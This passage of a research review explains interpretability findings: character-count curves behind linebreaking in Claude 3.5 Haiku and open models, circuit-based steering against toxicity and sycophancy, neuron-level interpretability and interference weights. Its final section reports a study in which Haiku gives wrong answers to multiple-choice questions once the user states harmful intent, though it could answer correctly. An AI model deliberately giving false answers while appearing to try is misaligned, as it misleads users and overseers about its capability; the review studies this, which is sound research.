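The features for remaining space appear about a third of the way through the model, and they respond the same way whatever the next word is. Later features combine the remaining space with the length of the likely next word. Some become active only when that word is too long to fit, and raise the probability of a newline, while others become active when it just fits, and lower that probability. In the graph for the "aluminum" prompt, the most influential feature was one that becomes active when the word is too long. Its two largest inputs came from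 a feature for saying "aluminum" and a feature for the approaching limit.

About 90% of the way through the model, the remaining space and the length of the next word lie in directions almost at right angles to each other. This makes the choice easy. Imagine a chart with the remaining space on the horizontal axis and the length of the word on the vertical axis. In the example, 8 characters remain. "Aluminum" needs 9 with its space, so it is at (8, 9), while "tin" needs 4 and is at (8, 4). The diagonal where the two quantities are equal separates all the words that fit from all those that don't:

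*break the line if length of next word > characters remaining*

(The paper prints this inequality reversed, which gives the condition for a word that fits.) If the two quantities shared one direction, a short word with little space could look the same as a long word with plenty of space, and no such boundary would work.

In Haiku, the boundary is a plane in three dimensions. The researchers calculated it from average activations and applied it to real text, where it predicted newlines with an AUC of 0.91. Given one position where a newline belongs and one where it doesn't, the plane ranks the first higher 91% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The score is good for such a simple rule, but the rule leaves out part of what Haiku does. Some of the errors arise because the researchers used the length of the true next word, which Haiku may not have predicted.

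The mechanism the researchers describe uses only the most likely next word. Haiku doesn't seem to check every possible word and give the newline the probability of all those that are too long. If it did, the words that fit would keep their relative probabilities. But the researchers found that its predictions at the end of a line were quite different from its predictions for the same text without newlines.

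### Changing the count inside the model

To test whether Haiku uses the character-count curve, Gurnee and colleagues removed its main dimensions from the residual stream at one early layer. Predictions became much worse where the next token was a newline and hardly changed elsewhere. As a control, they removed the same number of random dimensions.

Random dimensions are a weak control because a random subspace of a large residual stream contains very little of what the model is using. A subspace with as much variance as the counting dimensions would have been a harder test. The contrast between newlines and other tokens is more convincing, because removing something generally important should have damaged predictions of both.

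They also replaced one count with another in the "aluminum" prompt:

*new activation = original activation − average for the true count + average for the chosen count*

If the chosen count is 30 instead of 42, the activation indicates that 20 characters remain, so "aluminum" should fit. The researchers made the change at three early layers and at the last two words, so that the two counts stayed consistent. Substituting a range of counts changed whether Haiku predicted a newline, even when the researchers changed only the six main dimensions. A similar substitution in the two dimensions for remaining space also controlled whether it predicted a newline.

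These results show that the curves affect Haiku's output, but the researchers report the substitutions for only one prompt. They had thousands of wrapped lines, so they could have measured how often the newline appeared or disappeared at exactly the right count. That would have shown how precisely the six dimensions control the behaviour across texts and widths.

### Strings that disrupt the count

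If the counting heads measure from the last newline, drawing their attention elsewhere should make the count wrong. The researchers examined these heads on ordinary text and found that some that normally attend from one newline to the previous one also attend to the string "@@". Programmers' tools use "@@" in lists of changes to a file, where it can make sense to count from that string instead of the newline.

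They then inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt, which is unrelated to code, without changing the line lengths. The heads attended to "@@" as well as to the newline, and the insertion disrupted Haiku's newline prediction.

To see whether any odd string would do this, they tried 180 different pairs of characters in the same places. Most pairs changed the probability of a newline moderately, but the newline usually remained the most likely token. A few had a much larger effect, and most of these, such as ">>" and "}}", are common in code or separate pieces of text. In general, the more the counting heads attended to a pair, the more it changed the newline's probability.

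The effect also appeared when the researchers asked Haiku directly which of two lines was shorter. Inserting "@@" in a line could make Haiku choose that line, but if the text after "@@" was longer than the other line, Haiku chose the other line. We would expect both results if the count restarted at "@@".

These strings are some of the best evidence in the study. The researchers used the mechanism to predict a mistake that the task alone would not suggest, and the model's answers show that mistake. However, the evidence from the 180 pairs is only a correlation. An unusual string could draw the heads' attention and also disrupt other parts of the model. Restoring the heads' normal attention pattern with "@@" still in the prompt would show how much of the error comes from the heads.

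### Two descriptions of one object

Gurnee and colleagues regard the features and the curve as two descriptions of the same thing. The count can be described by which of the ten features are active and how strongly, or by a position on the curve. A boundary head can likewise be described as a set of connections between count features and width features, or as a single rotation.

With ten count features and, say, ten width features, a feature-by-feature description of one boundary head has to list up to 100 connections, while the geometric description needs only a rotation and an offset. The researchers call this difference a "complexity tax". A list of features may describe the computation accurately, but it is harder to understand than necessary because it leaves out how the features relate to each other.

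The geometric account has drawbacks too. Before the team could average activations by character count, they had to know that characters were the relevant quantity, which they learned from the features. For the more meaningful parts of the task, such as working out that element 13 is aluminum, they used only features, because nobody knows what curve to look for. The method also took a lot of their time, and they describe the result as showing that such structure exists rather than as a recipe for finding it.

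The two descriptions are equally good only if the features also cover the curve in a stable way. The team compared crosscoders of three sizes and found count features with very similar ranges in each. They conclude that this set of features is in some sense the standard one for the curve, perhaps because every line starts at zero, which fixes the position of the first feature. This eases the concern that a larger dictionary would cut the curve into ever more pieces.

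The agreement was not complete, however. Three features covered about the same range of 20 to 45 characters but responded differently to line width. One was active at every width, one mainly on wide lines, and one mainly near the limit. The dictionary therefore does not fully separate count from width. *Boundary Detection for High-Dimensional Point Clouds* (2026) treats the two together as a surface in its work on open models.

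The researchers also compared only dictionaries of different sizes, whereas Paulo and Belrose found that dictionaries of the same size can differ greatly when trained from different random starts. Bhalla and colleagues measured how many sparse-autoencoder features it took to reconstruct curves in Llama-3.1-8B for concepts such as days, colours and temperature. It took far more features than the curves had dimensions, because many features partly duplicated one another. The numbers were closer in Haiku, where ten features covered a six-dimensional curve. The two studies used different models, layers and types of dictionary, so it isn't clear which result is more typical.

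The method that Bhalla and colleagues used to group related features doesn't require knowing the quantity in advance, which is what Gurnee and colleagues ask for. It uses only whether each feature is active (*s* = 1) or not (*s* = −1), and fits a model borrowed from the physics of magnets:

*probability of a pattern ∝ exp(sum over pairs of J_ij × s_i × s_j + sum over features of h_i × s_i)*

The value *h* accounts for how often a feature is active overall. The value *J* for a pair is positive if the two features are active together more often than their *h* values would explain, and negative if they tend to exclude each other. Pairs of features on the same curve should have strong *J* values, positive for neighbours, which overlap, and negative for distant features, which are never active together. This method recovered known groups of features for temperature, colour and political bias,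 and found a new one for the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. The simpler method of comparing the features' directions did not separate the known groups.

Haiku's count features would be a good test of this method because their curve is already known. If the method grouped those ten features together without using character counts, it would be more credible on concepts that nobody can measure.

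### What the account leaves out

The researchers did not work out how Haiku combines the widths of several earlier lines into one limit. It might use the longest line so far, or an average that gives more weight to recent lines. Wrapped texts with one unusually long line could distinguish these methods, because each would produce a different limit. The researchers also did not study documents whose width changes partway through.

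The explanation of the last step is also incomplete. Many words consist of several tokens, and the length of the first token doesn't show whether the whole word will fit. Gurnee and colleagues say that Haiku must have some further mechanism for handling these words. They also did not study cases where several words of different lengths are about equally likely, or special formatting such as footnotes and links, where some characters may not count towards the length of the visible line.

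It is also unclear how much of the behaviour the circuit explains overall, because the team tested the important subspaces one at a time and did not report a faithfulness score for the whole circuit. The missing parts could be minor details or could matter for a large share of lines.

Gurnee and colleagues found similar curves, with the same ripples, for the row and column numbers of tables in Haiku. Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, report that the pattern extends only partly to other kinds of position and number in open-weight models. Gurnee and colleagues also published attribution graphs for a linebreaking prompt in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4B, which outsiders can use to start looking for the same mechanism.

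## Whether the geometry reproduces in open-weight models

Outsiders can't rerun the linebreaking study on Haiku, but they can look for its results in open-weight models. They can test whether an open model predicts newlines in the right places, whether it represents the character count along a curve, and whether its attention heads compare that curve with another one for the line width. In 2026 researchers tested the first two in several open models. The closest test of the attention mechanism used other counting tasks.

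### Which models predict newlines

In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, Sinii and Balagansky (2026) wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters. They checked whether a newline was the model's most likely next token wherever one belonged.

Models divide text into tokens differently, which makes their newline predictions hard to compare. One model may have a token for a newline alone, and another may have one for a newline followed by spaces. Sinii and Balagansky therefore counted any token containing a newline character, and added up the probabilities of all such tokens to measure how strongly a model predicted a line break. This rule works for any model, but they scored accuracy only where a newline belonged. A model that predicted a newline after every word would score 100%, so the evaluation should also count newlines predicted in the wrong places.

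GPT-2 models scored poorly at every size, from 12.3% to 19.7%. Pythia's score rose from 36.1% at 160 million parameters to 63.8% at 410 million. All the Gemma models, and all the Qwen3 models except the smallest, scored between about 60% and 78%.

Size alone therefore doesn't determine the skill. The largest GPT-2 has more than three times as many parameters as Pythia-410M but scored 44 points lower. Sinii and Balagansky suspect that the training data explain the difference, but they didn't test this. Their explanation is plausible because Pythia's data include source code, emails and court opinions, which often have fixed-width lines. Someone could test it by training two small models on the same text, but including the wrapped documents for only one of them.

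Llama-3.1-8B can predict where a line should break, but not very precisely. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, using line widths up to 300 characters. The model's first predicted newline missed the right place by 13.5 characters on average, and by 32.9 when the text contained only one to three earlier line breaks.

### The curve

Sinii and Balagansky trained a linear probe at each layer to predict the character count from the residual stream. At the layer with the best probe, they averaged the activations for each count and applied principal component analysis to the averages.

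| Model | Newlines predicted | Best layer | Variation in count explained by probe | Variation among averages in three directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12–20% (all sizes) | 6 | 36% | 78.8% |
| Pythia-160M | 36.1% | 3 | 74% | 95.4% |
| Pythia-410M | 63.8% | 6 | 72% | 97.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 64–75% (all sizes) | 18 | 49% | 98.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | not reported | 5 | 79% | 97.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 5 | 85% | 95.3% |
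| Gemma 2 9B | 77.9% | 11 | 87% | 93.9% |

In the models with good probes, the averages formed a smooth curve much like a helix. Todd and colleagues got nearly the same result for Llama, where the best probe was at layer 5 and three directions accounted for 96.8% of the variation.

Even if a probe can read the count from a model, the model won't necessarily predict newlines well. Probes read the count equally well in the two Pythia models, but the smaller model predicts far fewer newlines, so it may lack a later step in the computation. The probe reads the count poorly in Gemma 3 4B, although its family predicts newlines well. The model may store the count in a form that a linear probe can't read well.

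The curves also differ from Haiku's. In Haiku, a probe explained 98.5% of the variation after layer 1, whereas none of these models had its best layer among the first two. It took six directions to capture 95% of the variation in Haiku's averages, and the open models' finer twists beyond the third direction were usually less regular. An earlier draft, *Reproduction of the Anthropic's Counting Manifold* (Sinii, 2026), shows the curve for Llama 3.1 8B but doesn't establish any difference from Anthropic's result, and has placeholder text where the differences should be.

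Some of these differences may come from the setup. Sinii and Balagansky used a single line width, while Gurnee and colleagues used 28. Running Llama on all 28 widths would show whether it still needs only three directions.

The single width also makes the shape harder to interpret. The web version from T-Tech, where both researchers work, includes a measurement of how the curve rotates in its two main directions. In Llama, Qwen3 and Gemma 2, the best-fitting circle turned once every 155 characters or so, close to the line width. However, principal component analysis tends to turn any gradual change into waves about as long as the range analysed, so the match may come from the method. Even GPT-2 gave a fitted period of 177. Wrapping the text at 300 characters would help, because a real circle with a period of 155 would turn about twice along each line. (The curve turned clockwise in some models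 and anticlockwise in others, but this means nothing, because the analysis assigns the sign of each direction arbitrarily.)

### Does Llama use the curve?

To test whether Llama uses the curve, Todd and colleagues removed the curve's three main directions at layer 5. Linebreaking errors rose sharply at every width they tested, while removing three random directions had little or no effect. This is the same kind of evidence as in Haiku, and random directions are a weak control in both cases.

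They also tried to improve the behaviour by tidying the curve. They defined an ideal helix, with a target point for each count *c*:

*target = (cos(2πc/T), sin(2πc/T), c/T)*

*T* is the number of characters in one turn. They then rotated and scaled the helix to fit Llama's own curve, and trained a small set of added weights to move the average activation for each count towards its target. This training never used the model's predicted tokens, but it reduced the average linebreaking error from 13.5 to 7.3 characters. Ordinary training on the correct newlines reduced it to 4.6.

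A further test counts against the idea that Llama makes mistakes because its helix is blurred. When Todd and colleagues copied only the helix coordinates from the trained model into the original, the error barely changed, from 13.5 to 12.9. Most of the improvement must therefore depend on changes elsewhere in the activations. Ordinary training also produced the better model, though it hardly sharpened the helix.

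The choice of directions still seems to matter. In a parallel experiment on questions such as which month comes four months after June, training towards ideal circles raised accuracy from 36.3% to 73.3%. The same training in random directions lowered it to 28.4%.

### Features along the curve

Sinii and Balagansky also looked for the character count in public sparse autoencoders for Llama, Gemma 2 and GPT-2. They ranked features by how much their average activity varied with the count. Many of the top features were active over a limited range, as in Haiku. One Llama feature peaked near 62 characters, and one Gemma feature near 69. In each model, the peaks of the top 20 features covered almost the whole line.

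Sinii and Balagansky projected the activations of Llama and Gemma 2 onto the directions of the selected features and found that these directions contained nearly all of the curve. This is a weaker result than the one for Haiku, where Gurnee and colleagues rebuilt the curve from the features' actual activity, because the projection does not show that the features' activity tracks the count.

Automatic descriptions of these features sounded plausible but often had little to do with position. Such descriptions usually come from a language model that reads passages where the feature is most active, and a short passage may not show how far each word is from the last newline. Sinii and Balagansky don't report how often the descriptions failed, but plotting features' activity against the count is a more reliable way to find counting features than searching the descriptions.

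### The attention heads

Neither team looked for the heads that compare the count with the line width. Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, found similar heads in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct while studying prompts like "Write a 10-word sentence ending in the word 'telescope'".

Up to layer 18, patching in the activation at "-word" from a prompt that asked for a different length could make the model end its sentence early. After that layer, patching had almost no effect, so the length information must have already reached later positions. Three attention heads in layer 18 moved a noticeable amount of information from "-word" to later positions. One was most active early in the sentence, one in the middle and one just before the end.

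The same heads seem to handle lengths that the prompt doesn't state. Dunefsky and colleagues gave the model two random strings of equal length and then the start of a third. When they replaced the activations at the closing marks of the first two strings with those from shorter strings, the model usually predicted that the third would end at about the shorter length. Llama therefore stores a string's length at its closing mark, much as Haiku stores a line's width at the newline.

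The heads' queries at the current position and their keys at the closing mark lay on two curves. For two of the heads, the queries and keys matched best when the position was about equal to the stored length. For the third, they matched best somewhat earlier. The similarities also rippled, as they did in Haiku.

This is good evidence that the method of comparison isn't unique to Haiku, but it has gaps. Dunefsky and colleagues compared the curves only after the heads had transformed them, so they didn't show that the heads align the curves, as Haiku's heads do. They also chose the three heads by the size of their output, not by measuring what happened when the heads were removed. Two of the three researchers worked on the original study, so this isn't an independent replication.

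They didn't test linebreaking either, though a search of ordinary text suggested the heads are active near the end of table cells, DNA sequences and tweets. The obvious next step is to give the 70B model wrapped text, remove the three heads and see whether it breaks lines in different places.

### Is a geometric summary more stable than a list of parts?

The features in Llama's dictionary aren't the ones in Haiku's, yet both models have a counting curve. A geometric summary might therefore reproduce where a list of parts doesn't. Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues (2026), in *CircuitSteer*, measured both for the same circuits, on a smaller scale. Their method reduces a circuit to one direction per layer, which they use to steer Gemma-2-2B away from a behaviour:

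1. Run prompts that show the behaviour, and contrasting prompts that don't, and record the active sparse-autoencoder features in four layers.
2. Link two features in successive layers of the four if both are active on the same prompt and their directions have a cosine above 0.10.
3. Keep the 30 links whose frequency differs most between the two sets of prompts.
4. In each layer, average the directions of all the features that have a link. This average is the steering vector.

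The links are correlations, as Saadatinia and colleagues acknowledge, so this is a looser kind of circuit than one found by patching.

To test stability, they drew new prompts with two random seeds and compared the results for toxic text and for sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a view the user has expressed. In a separate test, they compared redrawn prompts with their original set. Both tests appear to use the same two redraws, since the steering results are identical.

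| Comparison | Edges (Jaccard) | Features (Jaccard) | Steering vectors (cosine) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, one redraw with the other | 0.765 | 0.861 | 0.898 |
| Toxicity, redraws with original | 0.429 | 0.462 | 0.827 |
| Sycophancy, one redraw with the other | 0.579 | 0.622 | 0.969 |
| Sycophancy, redraws with original | 0.224 | 0.273 | 0.767 |

The vectors always agree better than the edges do, partly because the vector doesn't depend on the edges once the features are chosen. Two circuits that connect the same features differently therefore give the same vector.

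Averaging also hides differences between the features. Suppose two circuits each have ten features in a layer and share five, a Jaccard index of 0.33. If all the features' directions have the same length and are at right angles, the two averages have a cosine of 0.50. If every pair of different features instead has a cosine of 0.3, the averages have a cosine of 0.91, because averaging keeps what the features have in common and partly cancels their differences. The cosine would be 0.81 even if the circuits shared no features.

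We can use the right-angle case to check the table. For circuits of equal size with a feature overlap of *J*, it gives

*expected cosine = 2J ÷ (1 + J)*

This is 0.93, 0.63, 0.77 and 0.43 for the four rows. The measured cosine is higher in every row except the first, so many of the replaced features probably pointed in directions similar to their replacements.

A stable vector is useful for steering, where only the combined effect matters. It is poor evidence that two searches found the same mechanism, because quite different lists can have almost the same average. A cosine of 0.9 also needs a baseline, such as the similarity between the vectors for toxicity and sycophancy. If those two were nearly as similar to each other, we would learn little about either behaviour from the agreement.

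The counting curves are averages too. In Llama, three directions account for 96.8% of the variation among the average activations, but the ideal helix accounts for only 69% of the variation among individual tokens, even within the helix's own three dimensions. Two models could therefore have very similar average curves even if one estimates the count much less reliably.

Two seeds can't establish much about stability. They give only one pair of circuits for each behaviour, so we can't tell how much the overlap varies. The lower agreement with the original prompts suggests that this pair was unusually close. Saadatinia and colleagues also report that the steering effect on sycophancy was 0.073 with a standard deviation of 0.003. With only two values, even assuming a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation extends to roughly 0.1, about 32 times the observed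 value and larger than the effect.

The vector is also sometimes unstable. Redrawing only the contrasting prompts for sycophancy, from the same kind of source, produced a vector whose cosine with the original was 0.446 and reduced the steering effect from 0.070 to 0.014.

More seeds would have taken little compute. One search on Gemma takes about 38 seconds on a single graphics processor, so 20 redraws would take about 13 minutes per behaviour and give 190 pairs to compare.

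## Fact recall traced through single neurons

Circuits built from the features of a learned dictionary are unstable partly because retraining the dictionary from a different random start can change many of the features. Neurons don't have this problem, since everyone who downloads Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gets the same neuron 2760 in layer 28. Studying them also doesn't require training a second network.

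Most researchers moved away from studying single neurons because so many neurons respond to unrelated things. In November 2026, researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme and at Goodfire argued for returning to them. Both groups examine how a neuron affects the rest of the model as well as which text activates it.

### One neuron and two Johns

The first example in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) is neuron 2760, which adds "John" both when Llama recalls the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it recalls who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron's output is the same in both cases, but someone who looked only at its inputs would probably see an unrelated mix of computing and religion. An automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John.

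A neuron in Llama multiplies two signals that it computes from the residual stream, and the product scales one fixed vector:

*activation = SiLU(gate signal) × second signal*

*added to the residual stream = activation × output vector*

SiLU leaves large positive values almost unchanged and maps large negative values to nearly zero. With a gate signal of 4 and a second signal of −2, the activation is about −7.9. With a gate signal of −6 and the same second signal, it is about 0.03, so the neuron adds almost nothing. In the John neuron, the gate opens only when the second signal is negative. The neuron therefore adds the negative of its output vector, and this negated vector represents "John".

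Shone and Dunlap use the Jacobian lens to find out what a vector stands for. The lens averages Jacobians over many token positions to read out the concepts in a model's intermediate layers (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, *Circuits Updates*).

The John neuron is easy to interpret, but it isn't necessarily a good target for editing facts. Switching it off to stop Llama from recalling who wrote the Gospel would presumably also weaken its recall of the password tool.

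### Three objections to neurons

Shone and Dunlap first tested the objection that one neuron often responds to several unrelated inputs. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This shows that a neuron usually contributes one concept at a time, but it could still represent different concepts in different cases. For example, a neuron could represent one concept when its activation is positive and another when it is negative, and the test would not detect this because the activation can't be both at the same time.

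The second objection is that a model may represent the same concept differently from layer to layer. Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Anyone tracing a circuit can therefore compare a neuron's output in an early layer with another neuron's output much later without first learning a translation between them.

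The third objection, that facts seem to be spread over many neurons, is largely right. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons. But these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so Shone and Dunlap conclude that facts are readable even though they are distributed.

Removing neurons one at a time could make all of them look unimportant, as with the backup heads in the indirect-object circuit. A list of the neurons behind a fact will also tend to be long, and its length will depend on the cut-off, so two analysts could produce different lists in which every neuron looked relevant.

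### Sorting a neuron's uses into modes

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire (2026) define a neuron's function by its connections. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight mixture-of-experts model. In each layer of such a model, a router sends every token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts.

For each neuron, the researchers trace the subcircuits it takes part in, meaning the earlier neurons that drive its activation and the later neurons that use its output. They then group similar subcircuits into clusters, which they call modes. For example, one neuron for Colorado has a rare mode for tornadoes. If texts about Denver activate it through neurons for American places, and texts about storms activate it through neurons for weather, the subcircuits fall into two clusters even though the neuron and its output vector are the same.

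Most neurons had a single mode or one mode that mattered far more than the others. Neurons with more than one mode had only a few. The study also includes random directions as baselines, which is the right kind of control, because if random directions had equally few modes, the result would not be specific to neurons.

Classifying a neuron by its modes can give a different result from classifying it by its output vector. The John neuron has one meaning based on its output, but it might well have two modes based on its subcircuits, because different earlier neurons presumably recognise the password tool and the Gospel. Counts of neurons with a single function are therefore hard to compare between studies.

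Tigges and colleagues also found that neurons exert most of their influence when they are strongly active, above the 97th percentile of their activations or below the 3rd. Descriptions work best in the same range. The team had AI agents run experiments on a neuron and write a short description of it, then tested the description in three ways:

- **Detection:** a judge model used the description to predict whether the neuron would activate in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
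- **Simulation:** the judge predicted the neuron's activation token by token where it was strongly active. Putting those predictions in place of the removed neuron repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired.
- **Synthesis:** a model used the description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The 73% is a share of the damage that can be undone, not of all the damage. If removing a neuron does 10 units of damage and at most 8 can be undone, predictions that undo 6 would score 75%, although 4 units remain.

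Simulation is the most convincing of the three because it measures an effect on the model. Detection against random text is a fairly easy test. The description "mentions of Colorado" would score well even if the neuron responded only to Colorado's sports teams, since random passages seldom mention Colorado. Passages that fit the description but don't activate the neuron would be a much harder test.

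### How many neurons does a prediction need?

Tigges and colleagues report that most of the model's neurons contribute little to its predictions at any moment. When they removed the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations, the loss (the model's average prediction error) rose by only 2.9%.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, replied that this figure comes from one model, and that it leaves out the shared expert, an MLP that processes every token and that Goodfire left intact. With the shared expert included, Goodfire's rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. If we rank all the active neurons together, 12% are enough for the same loss.

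The reply also covers 23 open models and measures how many neurons each one must keep per token to hold the rise in loss to 2.9%. In all four families of ordinary, non-expert models, larger models needed a smaller share but a larger number:

| Family | Smallest and largest model | Growth in parameters | Neurons needed per token | Growth in neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M, 27B | 100× | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
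| Qwen3 | 0.6B, 14B | 23× | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B, 7B | 7× | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B, 8B | 4× | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

Both sides can find support in this table. The number of neurons grows more slowly than the model, but 286,000 neurons for one token is far too many for a person to read. The number that matters for a circuit is how many of those neurons affect the behaviour in question, which could be much smaller.

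Some of the apparent selectivity of expert neurons may also come from the router. A neuron that only receives tokens about chemistry will look like a chemistry neuron. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective as they did with the router's grouping. Nobody has run this check on the model Goodfire used, where a token's identity has much less influence on which expert receives it, so the result may not hold for that model.

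### Are networks "already clean"?

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata (2026) proposes a much wider claim as a working hypothesis. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) had one main job. About 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood.

Earlier estimates of neuron interpretability were much lower. In a 2023 study of a one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. An OpenAI project that Cammarata started, also in 2023, found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its loosest measure.

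Better tools, larger models and looser definitions could each explain part of the change. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentage depends on the chosen thresholds. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so whether it represents one concept or several depends on how weak a response we count. Running one description method with fixed thresholds on every size of Gemma 3 would at least show how much model size contributes.

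A disagreement about why concepts share a neuron underlies the percentages. Superposition would put unrelated concepts together to save space, whereas Cammarata thinks concepts share a neuron because one grew out of the other. A neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the final neuron might think the combination was arbitrary.

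This is a good explanation of that neuron, but it is easy to connect two concepts after the fact. A blind test would help. Raters would see pairs of concepts that share a neuron, mixed with pairs drawn from different neurons, and judge which pairs are related. If they can't tell the two kinds of pairs apart, calling the concepts "related" doesn't explain much about the neuron.

Cammarata also reinterprets old evidence from the image model InceptionV1. Cammarata and Chris Olah found a well-known circuit there that seemed to spread a car feature over unrelated dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination. The model's last layer had almost no interpretable neurons, but 99% to 100% became easy to interpret after changes to the architecture, with model size and training data unchanged.

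However, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in the image model AlexNet, principal components of the activations gave more complete and more understandable explanations than neurons did. AlexNet is an old design, though, and Cammarata argues that old designs were unusually messy.

Even if most neurons each respond to a single concept, superposition could still occur elsewhere. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that a neuron can respond to unrelated concepts without superposition, for example when the model's features are at right angles to each other but don't line up with its neurons. Showing that superposition was the wrong explanation for some neurons therefore doesn't show that a network never represents more features than it has dimensions.

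### Interference weights

Connections between features can be in superposition too. Because all components share the residual stream, two features can have a strong connection even if they are never active together, as Ameisen and colleagues saw in their 18-layer model. Olah, Turner and Conerly call these connections interference weights in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (2025). They say that avoiding them was Anthropic's main reason for studying one prompt at a time with attribution graphs.

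In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) found clear examples in a one-layer transformer. They replaced its MLP layer with a transcoder and calculated the direct connection between every pair of tokens, features and outputs, which turned 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million "virtual weights".

In the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", for example, the model should predict "E" after the token "IN". But the largest virtual weight directly from "IN" to the output is for "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data.

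Turner and colleagues score each weight in two ways. Its effectiveness is how much it changes the model's predictions, and its helpfulness is how much the loss rises when they remove it. For a weight that leads straight to an output token, the first is

*effectiveness = ½ × weight² × average of [source² × p × (1 − p)]*

where *source* is the activation of whatever the weight comes from, and *p* is the probability of the output token. Take a source of 1. A weight of 3 towards a token with a probability of one in a million has an effectiveness of 0.0000045. A weight of 1 towards a token with a probability of 20% has an effectiveness of 0.08. The smaller weight is about 18,000 times as effective, because the larger one promotes a token that the rest of the model has already ruled out.

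The weight from "IN" to "Utions" was about a thousandth as effective as the best weights from "IN". It is also harmful because "Utions" never follows "IN", so any probability it receives is taken from tokens that might. When the researchers ranked the weights from "IN" by effectiveness, the weight to "E" rose to second place.

Overall, a weight's size was a poor guide to its helpfulness, but large weights weren't always misleading. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights led to pieces of Chinese characters. Effectiveness was a better guide. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, but among moderately effective weights, helpful and harmful ones were mixed.

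Removing the least effective 70% of the weights raised the loss by only about 0.01, from 3.38, but left around 100 million weights. In a random sample, 47.6% of the weights helped on average, so filtering out interference won't produce a circuit small enough to read. Turner and colleagues suspect the model would look simpler in some other set of units.

Neurons alone can't serve as those units, because the connection from "IN" to "utions" doesn't pass through the MLP layer and would be there however clean the neurons were. The example also gives a reason to be cautious about a neuron's output vector, which may favour words that never matter when the neuron is active. Shone and Dunlap take a sensible precaution by switching neurons off as well as reading their vectors.

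In these studies, strong neuron activations are easier to describe than weak ones, and highly effective weights are more often helpful than moderately effective ones. A circuit made only from the strongest parts should therefore be easier to interpret, but it may leave out many small contributions that together matter.

### Do neuron circuits reproduce better?

Using neurons removes one cause of disagreement, because two analysts who study the same copy of Llama have the same neurons to choose from, whereas they would get different sets of features if each trained a transcoder. Shabalin and Piotrowski's results suggest that this matters, since transcoder features that copied a neuron were more likely than the others to reappear after retraining.

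This is evidence that the parts are stable, but a circuit also depends on which parts the search selects. Prompts, scoring formulas and cut-offs can change that selection whatever the units are. Li and Subramani found that circuits made of single neurons varied enormously between prompts. Different prompts may really use different neurons, so this isn't a failed replication, but a neuron circuit found on one sample of prompts could look quite different on the next.

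It is therefore still unknown whether neuron circuits reproduce better than feature circuits. A direct comparison would use a few hundred facts in one open model, with several sets of reworded prompts for each fact. For every set, researchers would search for a neuron circuit and for feature circuits, using several transcoders trained from different random starts. If neuron circuits overlapped more across prompt sets than feature circuits did, even with the same transcoder throughout, neurons would have an advantage beyond being a fixed part of the model. If the difference appeared only when the transcoder changed, researchers could get the same benefit by sharing one transcoder.

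Experiments on fixed neurons don't always repeat exactly either. The *Neuron Persona Library* raised and lowered the activation of each of Qwen3-8B's 442,368 neurons and asked the model "Who are you?" With one layer 7 neuron raised, the model answered that it was a smallpox virus. When the activation changes were large, about a third of replies differed if only the batch (the set of prompts processed together) changed. Clear changes of identity were more reproducible, and 536 of 580 reappeared when the project repeated them in three batch layouts.

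A neuron's role is also specific to one set of weights. If Meta trained Llama again from a different random start, there would be no reason to expect neuron 2760 to stand for "John". Finetuning an existing model is less disruptive. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap compared neurons before and after finetuning and found that it reuses functions the neurons already had. Companies often finetune a model they have already trained, so descriptions of its neurons might remain useful from one version to the next.

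Production models may differ from the open ones in these studies. Cammarata reports similar results in open models with up to trillions of parameters, so size alone is probably not an obstacle. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that nobody outside the AI companies knows whether the techniques work on their unpublished architectures, though at least some of the work probably transfers.

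## Withheld answers and real incidents: explaining the behaviour of models in use

Most of the circuits so far explain how a model gets an answer right. Companies need explanations more when a model goes wrong, especially if it seems able to do better. *Interpreting Harm Pressure in Multiple-Choice Question Settings* (Goel, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces a small case of this kind in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

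They wrote 129 two-option questions and paired each with a statement that the user meant to do harm with the answer. In a made-up example, the user says that a neighbour's dog keeps barking and has to go, then asks which of two plants is poisonous to dogs. Haiku answered all 129 questions correctly without the statements, but only 62 (48.1%) with them.

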